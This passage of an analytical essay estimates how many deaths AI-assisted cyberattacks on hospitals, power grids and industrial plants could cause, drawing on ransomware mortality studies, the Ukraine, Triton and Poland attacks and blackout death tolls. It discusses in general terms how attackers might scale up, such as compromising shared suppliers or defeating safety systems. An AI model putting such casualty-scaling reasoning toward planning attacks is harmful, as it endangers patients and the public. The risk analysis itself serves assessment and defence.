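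Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. They estimated an increase of 0.13 points for hospitals in the same region, with a standard error of 0.15. But neighbouring hospitals can hold many more patients than the attacked hospital. If they held ten times as many, an increase of 0.13 points would mean about as many extra deaths as the attack caused in the hospital itself, and the study could easily have missed it.

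### A hundred deaths from one attack

An increase of 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points means one extra death for every 71 to 79 patients in hospital when the attack begins. A hundred deaths would therefore require about 7,100 to 7,900 patients like those in the study. Given the confidence intervals, the number of patients needed could be anywhere from about 4,400 to 24,500.

The appendix lists 148 attacked hospitals, so the 5,400 exposed patients average about 37 per hospital. That fits the hospitals' average of 3,334 Medicare admissions a year, or about nine a day, if a typical patient stays four days. At 37 patients each, attacks would have to hit roughly 200 hospitals to cause a hundred deaths. Ransomware hit 163 of 4,531 American general hospitals in the six years to 2021, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*.

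Two hundred is too many if all patients count, because the study covers only "fee-for-service" Medicare, in which the government pays hospitals directly. It leaves out older people with private Medicare plans and nearly everybody under 65. If all 1,300 beds in the San Diego system had been full, and every patient had been as vulnerable as those in the study, the attack would have caused about 17 or 18 deaths. At that rate, a hundred deaths would take attacks on 22 to 24 hospitals the size of the ones in that system.

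That number is too low, since younger patients are less likely to die. If the normal death rate among all patients were 2%, for example, and attacks raised it by the same 34 to 38%, they would have to affect 13,200 to 14,700 patients to cause a hundred deaths. That many patients would fill 40 to 45 large hospitals.

Longer outages would reduce the number of hospitals that attackers would have to hit to cause a hundred deaths, because more patients would come in while the computers were down. In the working paper, the death rate among patients admitted during the first week rose by 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points. Counting these patients would raise the estimated deaths by roughly half, but this estimate is less reliable because hospitals under attack can change which patients they admit. Severity also matters. In the 31 attacks that led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay scheduled care,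 the death rate among patients already in hospital rose by 1.28 to 1.87 points. All these figures leave out patients whom a hospital turns away, unless another hospital admits them, and some of those patients may die on the way or at home.

The largest attack in the working paper hit 22 hospitals. At the paper's average number of deaths per hospital, that would mean 10 or 11 deaths among fee-for-service Medicare patients, and perhaps two or three times as many if all other patients were included. A single attack would probably have to hit several times as many hospitals, or do much more damage at each one, to kill a hundred people.

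An attacker could try to reach that scale by breaking into many hospitals separately. AI makes this easier to attempt, but at the success rate of the Chinese group Vapor Panda, about one in 22, an attacker would have to try about 4,400 hospitals to get into 200. That is nearly every general hospital in the United States. Hospitals may be easier targets than foreign ministries, but the attacker would also have to lock all 200 at about the same time, before the first victims warned the rest.

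Breaking into one company that serves many hospitals would be more efficient than attacking them one at a time. Lawfare's *New Data Quantifies Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Providers* reports that 70% of ransomware attacks on American health care providers in 2021 hit several facilities at once, up from 18% in 2016. In July 2024, an accidental fault in a CrowdStrike update disrupted computers at many hospitals on the same day.

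A supplier usually provides only part of what a hospital needs, however, so its failure should do less harm to each patient. If losing a supplier's service were a fifth as dangerous as a typical ransomware attack, it would have to affect 36,000 to 39,000 patients to cause a hundred deaths. The attack on Synnovis led to one acknowledged death, although hospitals might not have recognised others. The most dangerous supplier to lose would be one that hosts the main records system for hundreds of hospitals, particularly if many of them were close together and could not take one another's patients.

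Two incidents in autumn 2026 show how far most attacks are from this scale. In October the University of New Mexico diverted ambulances for about two hours. That is short by ordinary standards, since hospitals in San Diego County together spent a median of 27 hours a day on diversion even before the 2021 attack. Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire was still diverting ambulances in early December, which is more worrying for local people who need urgent care, but it has only about 25 beds. Even if patients as vulnerable as those in the Medicare study filled every bed, the expected toll among them would be about a third of one death. Diversion alone doesn't show that anyone died or that the attackers used AI, so neither incident adds an established death to the count.

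### A hundred deaths across many attacks

The cumulative death toll is much closer to a hundred, and the toll from ransomware of all kinds has probably passed it. If attacks on American hospitals kept killing fee-for-service Medicare patients at the 2016–2021 rate of about one a month, the total would have reached a hundred between late 2023 and autumn 2024, and about 125 to 138 by the end of November 2026. This leaves out other American patients and the rest of the world.

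The rate of attacks may also have risen. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on American health care in 2025, according to the Republican Study Committee, a group of House Republicans. That is more than the Medicare researchers' database recorded in six years, though the two counts probably use different definitions, and many of those the FBI counted may not have affected a hospital.

Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official who now works for a security company, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the death toll from ransomware was "almost certainly in the hundreds today", according to Paubox's *Ex-FBI cyber chief pushes homicide charges for ransomware-linked deaths*. She started from an earlier figure from the Medicare research, at least 47 deaths by 2021. Several hundred deaths worldwide is possible, but "almost certainly" is too strong. The low end of the confidence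 interval is about 22 deaths among fee-for-service Medicare patients by 2021, or about 40 by now at the same rate. Even that is too high if many of the extra hospital deaths would otherwise have happened at home within the same few days.

Hardly any of these people could be identified, because a 34 to 38% increase in mortality accounts for only about a quarter of the deaths among exposed patients. Most of the estimated deaths also happened before attackers had capable AI agents, so they can't count towards a hundred deaths from AI-enabled attacks.

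## Whether attacks on power grids and industrial plants could cause a hundred deaths

A blackout can affect far more people than the closure of a few hospitals, but most of those people are healthy and can manage without electricity for a while. Blackouts are also harder for hackers to cause. Locking a hospital's office computers disrupts treatment at once, but the same attack on a power company may disrupt little more than its billing.

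### From the office network to the machinery

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organisation SANS and the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), divides an attack on industrial equipment into two stages. The intruder first breaks in and studies the network, then uses that knowledge to change what the equipment does. Many intruders never reach the second stage. Between 2014 and 2017, Russian intelligence officers broke into the business network of Wolf Creek, which operates a nuclear power plant in Kansas, according to an indictment described in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. The computers on that network were not directly connected to the plant's controls.

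Well-run plants keep their operational technology on a separate network with few links to the office network. An intruder who reaches it still has to learn what each breaker or pump does at that site, since two plants can use the same controller for different jobs. Protective devices also limit the damage. On a power line, a protective relay detects a dangerous current and disconnects the line. In a chemical plant, a safety system shuts the process down if the pressure or temperature leaves the safe range. If the power goes out, engineers can often restore it by driving to a substation and closing the breakers by hand.

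### Ukraine, Triton and Poland

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within half an hour of one another. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which attributes the attack to the Russian state. The outage lasted three hours at one company and, according to SecurityWeek, no more than six hours anywhere. The attackers had erased computers and disabled communications equipment to slow the recovery, so staff restored power manually. CISA reports no deaths or injuries. SANS and E-ISAC rated the impact on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected few of the country's consumers.

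A year later, malware cut power to part of Kyiv. CCDCOE's *Industroyer* explains that it opened the breakers by itself at a preset time, whereas people had operated them remotely in 2015. The University of Plymouth puts the number affected at between 100,000 and 200,000. Engineers switched to manual control, began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in about 75 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*. The more automated attack caused the shorter outage, and again there were no reports of anyone being hurt.

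Specialists disagree about what the 2016 attackers wanted. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial-security company Dragos, concluded that the blackout was meant only as a first step. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, which could have exposed equipment to physical damage, but this part failed. Marina Krotofil, who also studied the attack, told Archer News that the attackers "had all the possibilities to do more damage" and apparently hadn't intended to. She spoke before researchers had analysed the malware, so Slowik had more evidence. A later attacker could do more damage by correcting the programming failure that partly saved Kyiv, if Slowik is right, or by not holding back, if Krotofil is.

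The 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in the Middle East was more directly dangerous to life. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that the malware, Triton, was written for one model of safety controller running a small range of software versions. Triton gave the attackers control of the equipment meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. But bugs in the malware triggered the safety system, and the plant shut down twice. Neither the FBI nor the Department of Justice reports any injuries.

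Even if Triton had worked, it would have led to an explosion only if something else had gone wrong while the safety system was disabled, by accident or through further sabotage. The number of deaths would have depended on what the plant contained and how many people were nearby. An explosion at a refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005, while the gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands in 1984. An attack on a single chemical plant could therefore kill more than a hundred people, but only a minority of plants are that dangerous, and an attacker would have to defeat the safeguards at one of them.

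The most recent of these attacks took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, describes coordinated attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms and on a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. At the heat plant, security software blocked malware that would have erased the plant's data.

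In August 2026 the agency disclosed that the attackers had done more at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system there, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), but the operators reacted quickly and no customer lost heat. Investigators needed more than three months to work out that the attackers had got in by exploiting a misconfiguration that was common in Poland. No one was reported harmed at any of the sites.

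CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely matched that of Berserk Bear, also known as Dragonfly, the group that American prosecutors blame for the Wolf Creek break-in. CERT Polska knew of no earlier destructive attack by the group. If the attribution is right, a group that spent years gaining access to energy companies has begun using that access for sabotage.

### How blackouts kill

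No cyberattack has caused a blackout with a known death toll, so the best guide to the danger is blackouts with other causes. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations and gas facilities across Texas. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was unavailable, nearly half of the state's record winter demand. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid reliability standards (NERC), reports that more than 4.5 million people lost power. Some went without it for four days, while the temperature stayed below freezing for more than six.

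The state's final count was 246 deaths. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that 161 people died of cold and 25 of existing illnesses that got worse, for example because they couldn't get dialysis or oxygen. Another 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning, a common danger when people run generators or burn fuel indoors, and ten died in fires. The remaining 31 died on hazardous roads or in falls, and most of them would probably have died even if the power had stayed on. But the official count may have missed many deaths. The Texas Tribune (2022) reports that when the count stood at 151, BuzzFeed estimated that the true toll was four or five times as high, or about 600 to 750.

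New York's blackout of August 2003 was much shorter. Power failed at about 4:10 pm and returned to the whole city by the following evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimate that it caused about 90 excess deaths in the city. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from disease rose by 25%. Heat may not have been the main cause, because much of the outage fell at night, although the temperature had been above 32°C that day and people had no air conditioning. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists other possible causes, including stopped lifts, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

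On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours, in mild weather. The official toll was eight deaths, half of them from carbon monoxide or fires. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) used records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days (95% interval 28 to 300), more than half of them among women over 84. They found no clear excess in Portugal.

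The Spanish figure is uncertain. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated a similar 147 excess deaths, but with an interval from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Konstantinoudis and Riou also found no clear excess over the full week. The blackout may have killed very frail people who would have died a few days later, or the extra days of data may have added too much noise to show an effect.

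Evidence from nursing homes suggests that power cuts can do more than bring deaths forward by a few days. After Hurricane Irma, residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power had about 25% higher mortality within seven days and 10% higher within 30 days than residents of homes that kept it, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. About four times as many residents normally die in 30 days as in seven, so the 10% increase represents more extra deaths than the 25% increase.

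### Comparing blackouts in customer-hours

One way to compare outages is to multiply the number of customers cut off by the hours they went without power to get customer-hours. A customer is a household or business with its own connection. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* reports Flores and colleagues' estimate of 227 million customer-hours for Texas. The figures for New York and Iberia below are rough upper limits that assume 2.5 people per customer and ignore that many got their power back early.

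| Blackout | Customer-hours | Weather | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2021 | 227 million | Severe cold | 246 official; perhaps 600–750 |
| New York City, 2003 | Under 100 million | Hot | About 90 excess |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Up to 200 million | Mild | 8 official; 167 excess in Spain over three days |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Up to 1.35 million | Winter | None reported |

The Texas blackout was therefore at least 168 times as large as the Ukrainian one. Texas had about 1.1 official deaths per million customer-hours. At that rate, the Ukrainian attack would have killed one or two people. That is far too few to notice in mortality statistics, so people may have died even though no deaths were reported. Killing a hundred people at the Texas rate would take about 92 million customer-hours, or 68 times as many as in Ukraine. If BuzzFeed's estimate is right, 22 to 28 times as many would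 be enough.

But total customer-hours lost are a poor guide to deaths on their own. Iberia may have lost nearly as many customer-hours as Texas, yet it had about a thirtieth of the official deaths. The gap in excess deaths is smaller, partly because official counts pick up hypothermia more readily than a heart attack brought on by climbing stairs. BuzzFeed's estimate of excess deaths in Texas is about four times the estimate for Spain. Weather explains some of the difference, and duration explains much of the rest. A house takes time to get dangerously cold, an oxygen machine may have a battery, and a dialysis patient can wait a few hours more safely than several days. Seventy hours without power for one household is usually more dangerous than ten hours for each of seven, although both come to 70 customer-hours.

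By the same rough arithmetic, if the larger heat plant in Poland had stopped and its customers had died at the official Texas rate, a hundred people would have died in about eight days. At BuzzFeed's rate, it would have taken two and a half to three days. The real danger was probably lower, because customers would still have had electricity for heaters and Polish homes are built for cold winters. But a long heating failure could kill many people even if the electricity stayed on.

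### What AI would have to add

At the official Texas death rate, a six-hour outage would have to reach about 15 million customers to kill a hundred people, and a three-day outage 1.3 million. The 2015 attackers cut off an average of 75,000 customers per company, so they would have needed to hit about 200 such companies at once for six hours, or 17 for three days. AI agents can run many intrusions in parallel, which makes either attack more feasible, but breaking into many companies is not enough to cut off power. The Polish attackers reached more than 30 wind and solar farms in one day, and none stopped producing electricity.

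Making an outage last is harder than starting it. After the near-total collapse of the Spanish grid, operators were able to restore 99% of demand by seven the next morning because the equipment still worked. In Texas, the cold kept power stations and their fuel supplies out of action. To have the same effect, an attacker would have to damage equipment that takes a long time to replace, or keep interfering with repairs at many sites. AI could help an intruder hide and return, but crews could still close undamaged breakers by hand.

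AI might help attackers most in learning about the particular plant they are targeting. SANS and E-ISAC judged that the greatest strength of those who attacked Ukraine's power grid was their long reconnaissance. They may have spent six months or more inside the networks. An AI system that can read manuals, diagrams and network records might shorten that work and give defenders less time to notice the intruder. It could also find programming mistakes like those that spoiled the Triton attack. But documents don't show everything about how a plant behaves, and AI can invent findings, as Claude did in the 2025 spying campaign.

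There is little public evidence that attackers have used AI in this way. The Ukrainian and Triton attacks came before today's AI models. CERT Polska describes the destructive plan in Poland as partially automated, but ordinary scripts can provide that automation. In its December 2026 warning, the FBI did not report that an AI-assisted attacker had taken control of any energy company's equipment.

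SANS and E-ISAC noted that the methods used in 2015 were not specific to Ukraine, and the FBI warned that attackers could design something like Triton for other safety systems. But well-resourced state groups have so far caused only a few hours of blackout in Ukraine and a brief shutdown in Poland. AI may let less capable groups match those results, but even the most successful of these attacks fell far short of killing a hundred people.

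### Sabotage in wartime

Criminals and spies usually have reasons to avoid killing people, but a state at war may want civilians to be cold and in the dark. Such a state can also use missiles, which destroy equipment that a hacker might only switch off. In one December briefing during the war, Ukraine's Ministry of Energy reported more than 500,000 consumers without electricity in Kyiv and the surrounding region amid Russian attacks on energy sites, over twice as many as the hackers cut off in 2015.

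A state that is already bombing a power grid may therefore gain little from hacking it, unless it uses hacking to slow the repairs. If missiles black out a city for three days and a cyberattack adds a fourth, only the deaths caused by the extra day count as deaths from the cyberattack. It would be very hard to separate those deaths from the rest using mortality statistics, and even harder to establish whether AI had made the difference.

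Hacking is more useful against a country the attacker doesn't want to bomb. Poland is in NATO, so a missile strike on a Polish heat plant would risk a much wider war. CERT Polska compared the December attacks to arson and concluded that the attackers had meant to cut off people's heat. The attackers could choose when to strike, and they did so in freezing weather. Fear of retaliation may still deter a government from killing a hundred people this way, but a government that expects a short disruption could misjudge how long the heat will stay off.
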